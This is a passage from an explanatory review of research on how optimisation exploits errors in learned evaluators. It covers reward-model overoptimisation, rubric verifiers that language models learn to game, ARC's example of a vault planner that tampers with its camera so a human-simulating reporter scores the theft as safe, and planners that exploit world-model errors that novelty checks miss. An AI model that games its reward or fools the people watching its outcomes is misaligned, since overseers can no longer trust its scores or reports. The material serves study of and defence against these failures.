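The best-known measurements of the rise and fall come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because they needed a vast number of quality judgments, they replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then selected answers using a smaller model's score and measured the gold model's score for those answers.

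The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the curve closely followed

**gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL**

Here α and β depend on the reward model, and the score of an unselected answer is set to zero. Gao and colleagues found this formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Bakshi and Bose later explained why the square root of KL is a natural scale. For gentle search, the gain in true value is proportional to it, and the correlation between score and true value among the proposals determines the slope.

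In the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the best result came with 19 candidates (a KL divergence of 2), the planner would do worse with more than about 8,100 candidates (a KL divergence of 8) than with no selection.

Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold score. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, which trains the language model on the scores, the gold score also rose and then fell, but both took much more KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare different methods of search. A small change aimed at raising the score can matter much more than a large change unrelated to the score, which may have no effect.

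Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, because simple regressional noise would only slow the rise. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion after examining two other reward models, whose scores were broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but a language model that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause a fall, they suspect that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments depended on true quality.

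The gold model was a stand-in for people, so these experiments do not measure any gap between its judgments and what people want. More recent work, including *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), has found the same pattern in best-of-n selection.

### Choosing programs with a learned verifier

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested the same effect with a true value that a computer can check exactly. Each of their 60 tasks had a hidden program of four simple steps, such as "add 1", "double" or "square". A candidate program's true value was the fraction of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output.

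The experiment compared two ways of picking the best of n random programs. The first ran every program and checked its outputs. The second used a learned verifier, a simple statistical model fitted to 1,000 labelled random programs for each task. The verifier predicted a program's value from its steps and pairs of steps, without running it.

Randomly chosen programs had an average true value of 0.079. With 2,048 candidates, the execution check found programs with a true value of 0.831. The verifier's scores also kept rising as candidates were added, but the true value of its picks peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 by 2,048. The extra search erased most of the earlier gain, though the verifier's picks were still slightly better than random programs.

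Reddy M and Karmakar then repeated the test with about ten billion possible programs, using criteria they had registered in advance, and the collapse did not recur. A simple verifier's picks levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that chance could explain. A stronger verifier's picks were still improving at 4,096 candidates, reaching 0.357. So a learned verifier does not always fail under heavy search, at least in the range they tested, and a better one can postpone or avoid the collapse.

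They also tested whether refitting a verifier on the results of its own choices would correct its errors. In each of ten rounds, the verifier chose the 32 most promising programs out of 512. The researchers ran those programs, added the results to its training data and refitted it. The true value of its top pick rose from 0.154 to 0.306. Without refitting, it fell from 0.154 to 0.125. Refitting also beat a fixed verifier in the larger test, with 0.312 against 0.180 for the simple verifier and 0.358 against 0.272 for the stronger one.

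Refitting the verifier on its own top picks helps because they include the programs it overrates most. In the small test, 150 labels on its own picks improved the verifier more than 1,500 labels on random programs did. This advantage did not carry over to real Python code, where one verifier scored programs for many different problems.

In a last experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar replaced selection with reinforcement learning, training a small language model to write Python programs using a learned reward model's scores. With a fixed reward model, the share of tests the programs passed peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063, while the scores kept rising. When they refitted the reward model every 25 steps, using real test results for 10% of the recent programs, the final share was 0.397, against 0.460 for training directly on the tests. Each figure comes from a single training run. Refitting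 on another language model's estimates instead of test results gave 0.288, and those estimates differed from the real results by 0.32 on average.

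## Plans that exploit errors in the reporter

A planner can choose a bad plan even when the predictor forecasts its consequences perfectly. In the photograph plan, the predictor's internal state represents the pedestal as empty, but the reporter gives the plan the highest score. ARC's 2021 report describes how ordinary training could produce such a reporter.

### Two reporters with the same training error

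Christiano and colleagues suppose that people and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, but with different variables. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It searches the predictor's points in space for the one where the diamond is, matches that point to one of the person's categories, and answers accordingly. The human simulator uses only the video so far, the planned actions and the forecast video to infer what a person watching would believe.

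Training cannot separate the two, for the following reasons.

1. In the easy training scenes, people's answers are correct. Even when the weak AI tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily enough for anyone watching to tell.
2. Training adjusts the reporter until it reproduces these answers. The direct translator reproduces them because they are true, and the human simulator reproduces them because people gave them. Both have the same training error, so the data gives no reason to prefer either.
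3. A stronger planner then proposes plans that no person can follow. What people would believe now differs from what the predictor's state implies, and the two reporters give different answers.

If people mislabel even a few training scenes, the data favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

Suppose the planner is comparing three plans. The first is to lock the doors, which keeps the diamond safe 80% of the time, and the camera shows the theft when the locks fail. The second is the blanket plan, in which the vault drops a blanket over the camera while the thief takes the diamond, and a person who sees the screen go black assumes the diamond was stolen. The third is the photograph plan.

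| Plan | Chance that the diamond stays | Human simulator's score | Direct translator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Blanket over the camera | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Plans like the first two can appear in the training scenes, where the reporters agree. With the human simulator, the search picks the photograph plan over locking the doors, because real defences sometimes fail visibly in the forecast video, while a good picture of a diamond looks right every time. The search therefore favours tampering whenever the planner can find a reliable way to do it. A more accurate predictor can make this worse, because it is better at forecasting which fakes will look convincing.

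### Would better labels help?

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to collect training examples that the human simulator would get wrong. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scenes. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while a watcher checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the watcher gives the wrong answer, so training penalises it.

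But a reporter that imitates a watcher thorough enough to check for all hundred flaws would match the operator's labels. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics no person knows, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the same problem returns if the predictor has learned things the assistants can't explain. Assistants that could explain everything it has learned might take far more computing power to train than the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data is not enough and that the training method must also favour direct translation in some other way.

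Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The theorem is that no training method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct, because the method might instead produce a system that simulates the evaluation. In one of their examples, a system reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot directly check its answers about whether it was sunny.

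The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that training usually produces a human simulator. It also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

### A planner with a perfect predictor

To measure the harm that a faulty reporter causes on its own, an experiment needs a predictor that makes no mistakes. Bakshi and Bose achieved this with simulated robots by having the planner, in most of their runs, use the simulator itself to predict what each plan would do. In those runs, any error in judging the predictions had to come from the learned scorer, which acts as the reporter.

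Their main tasks were making a two-legged "cheetah" run, making a one-legged robot hop, and using a robot arm to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. For each task they trained a network, the "cloned policy", to imitate existing behaviour; for the arm, this was ten scripted demonstrations. The cloned policy can act without search, and it also gives the planner its starting point. At each moment, the planner does the following.

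1. It takes the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps and makes 256 variations by adding random noise.
2. It runs each variation in the simulator, and the scorer adds up the rewards along the way.
3. It averages the variations, giving each a weight proportional to e^(score/λ), and carries out only the first action of the average.
4. It repeats the process from the new position.

Engineers call this method model predictive path integral control. Lowering λ strengthens the search, since the search strength η used earlier is 1/λ. Here, gentle search uses λ = 3 and hard search uses λ = 0.01, which gives nearly all the weight to the top-scoring variations.

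The scorer is a small neural network trained on comparisons. A person or a program picks the better of two short recordings, and the network learns to give the preferred recording a higher total reward. For the two walking robots, crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs per task, and their choices matched the true ranking on 73% of the cheetah pairs and 64% of the hopper pairs. For the arm, a program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, with some deliberate noise, and was right on 86–88% of pairs.

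Bakshi and Bose also labelled some pairs themselves. They saw two clips side by side in random order and could answer "can't tell". On the drawer task each labelled 300 pairs, and when they chose a clip, their choice matched the true ranking almost 98% of the time.

The table gives the true return, meaning the total true reward over an episode. The last column gives the return for a planner that scores plans with the true reward.

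| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

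The worst result came from the scorer trained on one person's drawer labels. Hard search with this scorer earned 76% less than the cloned policy and left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy had opened it in 10 out of 10. Gentle search opened the drawer every time, but did no better than averaging the noisy plans without selecting among them (851 against 852).

More labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search reached 948 on the drawer task, better than the cloned policy, but only 319 on the plate task.

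The hopper results are weak evidence of exploitation, because hard search lowers the return even with the perfect scorer. That return drops from 575 under gentle search to 396 under hard search, a larger drop than with the learned scorer. Under harder search the robot usually falls over before the episode ends, and a 20-step score misses any fall after those 20 steps. The gap between the two scorers under hard search is small enough to be due to chance. On the cheetah, drawer and plate tasks, hard search raises the return with the perfect scorer but lowers it with the learned scorer, so the learned scorer's mistakes explain the loss.

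The window-opening task, where search always helped, seems to differ from the others in the quality of its proposals. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan makes it worse on average, so selection has to make up that loss before search can help. On window-opening, the noise lowers true return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and selection raises it by two or three times that amount. On the other tasks, the noise lowers true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and the learned scorers recover only part of the loss.

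### Why the accurate labels failed

The human labels were almost always right, but the scorer trained on them was the worst one to plan with. The problem seems to come from the pairs that the labeller didn't rank. The labeller marked 55 of the 300 drawer pairs as "can't tell", and training treated each of these as a tie.

Bakshi and Bose retrained the scorer on altered versions of the same 300 pairs. When they ranked every pair by its true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result. But when they dropped the 55 undecided pairs and ranked all the others correctly, hard search never opened the drawer.

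The planner chooses among 256 variations of a single plan, many of them nearly equally good, so the scorer needed the order of the close pairs. A scorer that only separates good attempts from hopeless ones helps little with that choice. Even with the complete true ranking, four runs out of ten failed, so 300 comparisons were probably too few in any case.

Developers usually check a scorer by its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons it gets right among those kept out of training. In the settings where search did harm, this accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 and was highest for the scorer trained on human labels. The check misses the harm because it uses recordings from the labelled data, while the planner chooses among its own proposals.

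A scorer can perform very differently on labelled data and on the planner's proposals. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but the correlation between its scores and the true returns of the planner's proposals was only 0.07. The hopper scorer showed the reverse, with a correlation between its scores and true reward of only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals. In 11 of 13 settings, the correlation on the proposals predicted the initial effect of search to within 6%.

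### Overrated states and lucky scores

Bakshi and Bose divide the failures into two forms by checking how the scorer's rating of the episode changes as the planner searches harder.

With synthetic drawer labels, the rating rose sharply while the true return fell. In a recorded run, the arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace that the training data never covered, and stayed there. The scorer rated that corner highly, which looks like an extremal Goodhart effect.

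On the plate task, and with human labels, the scorer's rating of the episode fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose think that at each step the planner picked a plan whose score was too high by chance, carried out one action, and then scored a new set of plans from the new position. On this account, the predicted reward never arrives because the next choice follows a different chance error. This would be the optimiser's curse repeated at every step. In one run with human labels, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the drawer's handle.

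These explanations fit the recordings, but the experiments do not prove them. On the plate task, the selected plans were truly better than the average proposal over their own 20 steps. The loss arose because the planner carries out only each plan's first action and the episode continues after step 20, neither of which those scores account for. Unfamiliar states alone are not enough to cause harm, since the window-opening robot spent most of its time in them even without search.

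This distinction affects whether a repair works. Penalising plans on which five scorers disagreed restored most of the return on the drawer task when the labels were synthetic, but had almost no effect when they came from humans.

Two further checks suggest that the results do not depend on the perfect predictor or on this kind of scorer. Bakshi and Bose replaced the simulator with learned models of the robot's movements, and hard search still lowered the true return from 377 to 255 on the cheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. With the same learned models, a planner using the true reward still beat the cloned policy. Bakshi and Bose also trained a scorer on camera images instead of the robot's exact position. Its held-out accuracy was almost the same (0.87), but hard search opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

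All of this took place in simulation with small networks, the human labels came from two people, and most results average only ten runs.

### Opening the wrong drawer

A reporter can also misjudge an outcome that the camera shows clearly. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on the scores of Robometer, a model that judges from camera frames whether a robot has followed an instruction. Training selected behaviour by its score, much as a search would, although the robots did not search when acting.

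The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. When Luo and colleagues trained on Robometer, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and hardly changed the wrong-drawer rate. The effect carried over to a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% of trials to 24% after training on Robometer and to 10% after training on true success.

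Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to chance. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to videos of the middle drawer opening.

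This follows from the rule for search strength given earlier, that a little more selection favours whatever scores above the current average. The untrained policy's average score was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, so training made both more common and attempts that did nothing less common. Luo and colleagues used similar reasoning to predict the results of a block-stacking task before training. Stacking the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in the one arrangement where they expected trouble, and disappeared in the other two.

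### Language models graded by checklist

When a language model answers a question, the answer is the outcome being graded, so the grader needs no predictor and any error in the score comes from the reporter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied a common way of grading open-ended answers. Each question comes with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A second language model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met.

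Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical and science questions with two verifiers. The weak one was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

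| Verifier | Wrongly credited share, medical | Wrongly credited share, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the trained model's new gains came increasingly from the verifier's mistakes. On HealthBench, a separate medical test that uses rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316.

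The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the exact one.

The panel also consists of language models, so it could share some of these blind spots. But the same divergence appears when a computer can calculate the true reward exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found that the score from a lenient verifier reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

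A stronger verifier also cannot correct a rubric that omits something important. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including content such as facts and disclaimers, and only about 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors and other unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when not given it. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long. On a seven-point scale, they scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual accuracy and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

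## Plans that exploit errors in the predictor

A perfect direct translator would stop the vault from choosing the photograph plan but not the gate plan, because the predictor itself wrongly forecasts that the gate will hold against a thief with a cutting torch.

### Honest answers about a wrong forecast

Christiano and colleagues define a method as successful if the system never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. A wrong answer counts against the method only if the system understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the system knows that it is wrong. The reporter therefore does not have to correct the predictor's errors.

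"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives no formal definition of knowledge but lists some informal signs of it. One is that the system's forecasts are much better than they would be if the fact were false. In the photograph plan, the predictor forecasts a steady image of a diamond, and the camera will show one because the printed picture is there. The system therefore knows about the picture, and a reporter that calls the diamond safe has failed. In the gate plan, the predictor forecasts a trapped thief, but the camera will show him cutting his way out. The forecast would have been accurate only if the gate had held, so the system does not know that the diamond will be stolen, and a reporter that answers "safe" meets the definition of success.

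Christiano and colleagues note in passing that a trusted person who operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching may think of a trick that also fools the predictor. The direct translator would then give the wrong answer.

Suppose the planner compares the gate plan with locking the doors, which keeps the diamond safe 80% of the time. The direct translator gives the doors 0.8 and the gate 1, so the planner chooses the gate and the diamond is lost. If the predictor had instead given the gate a 60% chance of holding, the translator would have honestly reported 0.6 and the planner would have locked the doors. But a search for the highest score favours plans that the predictor is confident will work, including those it is wrong about.

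### Two models that rank policies in opposite orders

Researchers call this problem model exploitation. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give it a formal definition. They compare policies, which are rules that set the probability of each action in each situation. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards discounted. A learned world model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

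**J(π) > J(π′) in the real world, but J(π′) > J(π) in the learned model**

Both sides use the same reward, so the definition assumes a perfect reporter. Locking the doors and dropping the gate are such a pair, because locking the doors is better in reality (0.8 against 0) and dropping the gate is better in the model (1 against 0.8).

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that such pairs are almost unavoidable when policies can vary continuously. The only exceptions are when the learned model ranks all the policies in the order of their real-world performance, and when all the policies perform equally well in the model or in the real world.

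For example, suppose a policy has two dials, one for how often the vault locks its doors and one for how often it dims its lights. In reality, each notch on the door dial adds 1 to the value and the light dial has no effect. The learned model predicts the door dial's effect correctly, but it also predicts that each notch of dimming adds 1. Turning the door dial down one notch and the light dial up two therefore lowers the true value by 1 and raises the forecast value by 1, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. Such a change exists wherever the direction of fastest improvement in the model differs from the true one. If the two directions are the same everywhere, the forecast and true values rank all policies in the same order.

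Limiting the planner to good policies does not avoid the problem, because the result still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic.

However, the theorem only shows that a reversed pair exists. The reversal may be tiny, and the search may never reach it. In the dial example, the model is exploitable by the definition, but a planner that maximised the forecast would lose nothing. It would turn both dials all the way up, which is also one of the best policies in reality.

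### Short lists of policies

The definition follows an earlier one for reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that an imperfect reward can be safe if there are only finitely many policies to choose from. To prove this, they gradually changed the true reward into its opposite. At some point, two policies tie for the first time. The reward at that point differs from the true one because it no longer separates those two policies, but it does not yet rank any pair in the wrong order.

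This argument does not carry over to world models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a counterexample that can be pictured as a guard moving between two rooms. Each room has two buttons, one of which earns a point. The first policy presses the correct button in both rooms, the second in only one, and the third in neither. However the guard moves between the rooms, the first policy earns the most and the third earns nothing. Changing the world model can therefore never produce the tie that the gradual argument requires.

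This list is safe because every world model ranks it correctly. Other short lists are not safe, as the examples of the doors and the gate show. Bhamidipaty and colleagues know of no simple rule that separates safe lists from unsafe ones, and they doubt that one exists.

They also prove that any reversal caused by a wrong world model could equally have come from a wrong reward function combined with a perfect world model. So an engineer who sees only that the planner preferred the worse of two policies cannot tell which part of the evaluator was wrong.

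### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Since small reversals may not matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when large ones are impossible. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, so that a pair counts only if the world prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ be the model's worst one-step error, which is the largest gap between the real and the forecast probability of any event, in any situation and after any action. The planner's effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which it discounts each further step. A factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. No reversal larger than ε can occur if h is at most

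**H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2**

With a tolerance of 1 and a worst error of 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps.

The proof has three steps.

1. For any single policy, the forecast of total reward is wrong by at most B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.
2. To reverse a pair by more than ε on both sides, the model must underrate the better policy or overrate the worse one, and the two errors must add up to more than 2ε.
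3. Each error is at most B, so no such pair exists if B is no larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula.

A small example reaches the limit exactly. Suppose the vault has two clamps and earns 1 point for each step on which it still holds the diamond. One clamp never fails, and the other has a 1% chance at each step of losing the diamond for good. Over a horizon of 11 steps, the clamps are worth 11 and 10 points. A learned model that confused the two would be wrong by one percentage point at each step, but it would rank the worse clamp a full point above the better one.

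The safe horizon grows slowly as the model improves. Cutting the worst error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the horizon only about ninefold, from 11 steps to 101. A simpler and slightly more cautious rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

Beyond the safe horizon, a large reversal is possible but not certain. Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed the largest reversal for two pairs of small models with a horizon of 10. The formula gave upper bounds of 8.79 and 8.52, while the actual largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35.

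A bigger difficulty in practice is that δ is the worst error anywhere. The predictor gives the gate a 100% chance of holding against a torch, and the real chance is 0, so δ is 1. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 2 steps, even if every other forecast is perfect. Engineers usually measure a predictor's average error on data like its training data, and that average can be small even when the worst error is large. The theorems also assume a finite number of situations and actions.

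### Searching longer and failing more often

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured what happens as a planner searches longer with a learned predictor. They used latent world models, which forecast a compressed representation of the camera image (a "latent state") instead of the image itself. The planner receives a picture of the goal, and a plan's predicted cost is the distance between its predicted final latent state and the latent state of that picture.

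Their main planner uses the cross-entropy method, which works as follows.

1. It draws 300 random action sequences, each 25 actions long.
2. The predictor forecasts where each sequence will end, which gives its predicted cost.
3. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and shifts its random draws towards them.
4. It repeats this 30 times and returns the average of the final distribution as its plan.

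Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every iteration. On the Wall task, where an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room, the plan's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout.

They also computed each plan's true cost by applying the same distance measure to the image the simulator actually reached. This true cost rose after iteration 11. Because both costs use the same measure, the growing gap between them must come from the forecasts.

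Early in the search, most of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans reflects a difference in their true costs. On Wall, 85% of the predicted difference was real at iteration 10, but only 44% was at iteration 20, so by then the planner was selecting mostly on the predictor's errors.

Without a comparison of this kind, errors elsewhere in the system are easily blamed on the predictor. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a latent world model whose planner failed to reach distant goals. The model's forecasts were still fairly accurate 75 steps ahead, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead. The failure came from the distance measure, which corresponds to the reporter. Beyond a certain distance, moving away from the goal reduced the measured distance. Replacing only this measure raised the share of distant goals reached from 26% to 98%. *The Planning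 Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) also reports that planners looking five steps ahead fail when the target is further away than that, even with the real simulator as a perfect predictor.

### Why the bad plans look normal

A natural safeguard is to reject any plan whose predicted future looks unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues took problems that the planner had solved at some iteration and tested whether several such novelty scores could distinguish later plans that still worked from those that no longer did. For each score, they measured the probability that a random failing plan is rated more novel than a random working one, where 0.5 is chance level.

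| Score | Wall | Cube (a robot arm moves a cube) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The scores fail because the planner searches for actions whose forecast ends at the goal, and the goal is an ordinary scene. The forecast therefore looks realistic even when the actions will not produce it. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image would be. The forecast for the gate plan also shows a familiar outcome, a thief caught behind a gate, which happened in many training scenes.

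Checking the size of the planned actions helps a little when they are extreme. Scores based on size reached 0.61 to 0.63 on Wall, but at most 0.56 on Cube. Tian and colleagues also tried forbidding any action outside the range of the training data. On Wall, this cut the share of solved problems on which the final plan failed from 52% to 37%. On Cube, the share stayed at 16%, because the failing plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the predictor gets wrong.

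*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* is more optimistic about detection. It hypothesises that false forecasts concentrate where the training data has few examples of a situation together with an action, and that simple signals can find these gaps. This is compatible with the failure of the scores on Wall and Cube. Those scores were based on the predicted future or on the actions, and a sequence can be rare even when both look familiar separately.

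### Reading the actions back from the forecast

Tian and colleagues' own remedy is the round-trip check, a four-step test of whether the planned actions match the forecast. If the forecast shows the agent moving a short distance but the planned actions are large enough to move it a long way, something is wrong.

1. A small network trains on real recordings. It sees two successive latent states and learns to estimate the actions that led from one to the other.
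2. For each candidate plan, the network reads the predicted states and estimates the actions that would have produced them.
3. The planner compares these estimates with the actions in the plan.
4. It adds a penalty for any mismatch to the predicted cost, and then ranks the candidates as before.

The world models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five actions lead to the same state. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On one task it recovered the sum almost perfectly but estimated the individual actions no better than guessing their average would. A version of the check that compared individual actions penalised good plans too, and reached a success rate of 0.64 on Wall, against 0.76 for the version that used sums.

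A good plan ranks above a bad one if the bad plan's extra mismatch penalty is larger than its advantage in predicted cost, so the check can work without detecting every bad plan.

The table shows results for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, some of which used the path integral method described earlier. "Lost" is the share of problems solved at some iteration that the final plan failed to solve. The last two columns give the final plan's success rate.

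| Task | World model | Planner | Lost | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | Path integral | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | Path integral | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | LeWM | Path integral | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
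| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| PushT | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Path integral | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

(For the path integral method, the "lost" column refers to the averaged plan and the success columns to a sampled one.)

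The check raised the success rate in all seven combinations that lost 14% or more, and the gain was statistically significant in five of them. In the other six combinations it brought no significant gain, and in five of those the success rate was lower with it. The check added 0.2% to 3.1% to the planning time on the tasks where Tian and colleagues timed it. They recommend measuring the losses first and not adding the check to planners with small losses.

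Stopping the search early was less effective. The plain planner reached only 0.56 on Wall, even at its best iteration. Tripling the number of candidates did not significantly improve results on any of the three main tasks.

These figures are for planners that make one plan and carry it out to the end. Many real systems replan every few actions, which lets them recover from a bad plan. With replanning, the plain planner solved 88% of the Wall problems and the check added almost nothing, partly because the standard settings stop each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. On Cube, the check still raised the success rate from 70% to 81%. Replanning would not help when the first action does harm that later actions can't undo, such as letting the thief out of a vault.

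### Faulty labels, and searches that did little harm

The worst losses came from a mismatch in the Wall data, where each recording contains camera images and a stored position for the agent. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The world model learned both rates, and it predicted that an action would change the agent's position by half the true amount. The failing plans exploited this error with actions that were too large.

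After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the DINO-WM model further, its success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the share of problems lost fell from 52% to 5%. The same extra training on the faulty positions reached only 0.42 on a smaller set of problems, so the improvement came from correcting the positions. The round-trip check had reached 0.76 without anyone knowing about the fault.

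The headline result therefore mostly reflects one flaw in one dataset, and is little guide to how much a typical planner loses. It does show how thoroughly a search can exploit a flaw that the usual test misses, since the model's error on held-out data looked normal. The flaw cannot explain the losses on Cube and Reacher, which are different tasks with different data. On TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues repaired another flaw in the model, which cut its average error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of problems lost rose from 7% to 10%.

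The two combinations with no losses show that long searches can also be harmless. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' theorem implies that those world models almost certainly rank some pairs of policies wrongly too, but the search did not end on a plan that failed because of such an error.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, looked for signs that a stronger optimiser exploits a learned model's errors more, and found none. A simulated robot drove to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Two of the planners only sampled action sequences. A third, which might be expected to find more of the model's errors, started from a sampled plan and used the slope of the learned model to find a better plan nearby, repeating this for up to 40 rounds.

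Younger compared the return that the model predicted for each plan with the return the robot then received. The predictions were too high by nearly the same amount for every planner. The average excess ranged from 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps, and from 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps. Younger attributes this shared excess to the value network, which was trained to predict values above the average return in the data. Giving the sampling planners 128 times as many samples also changed little. On the easier task, the path integral planner's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, while the cross-entropy planner's fell from 0.98 to 0.94. The share of the cross-entropy planner's episodes that ended in a violation, such as entering a hazard, rose from 18% to 26%.

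The model's warnings were also fairly reliable. When Younger required the robot to stay at least 10 centimetres from every hazard, 93% to 98% of each planner's violations came soon after a plan that the model had marked as unsafe. In those cases, the model had predicted the danger correctly, but the planner had found no better plan.

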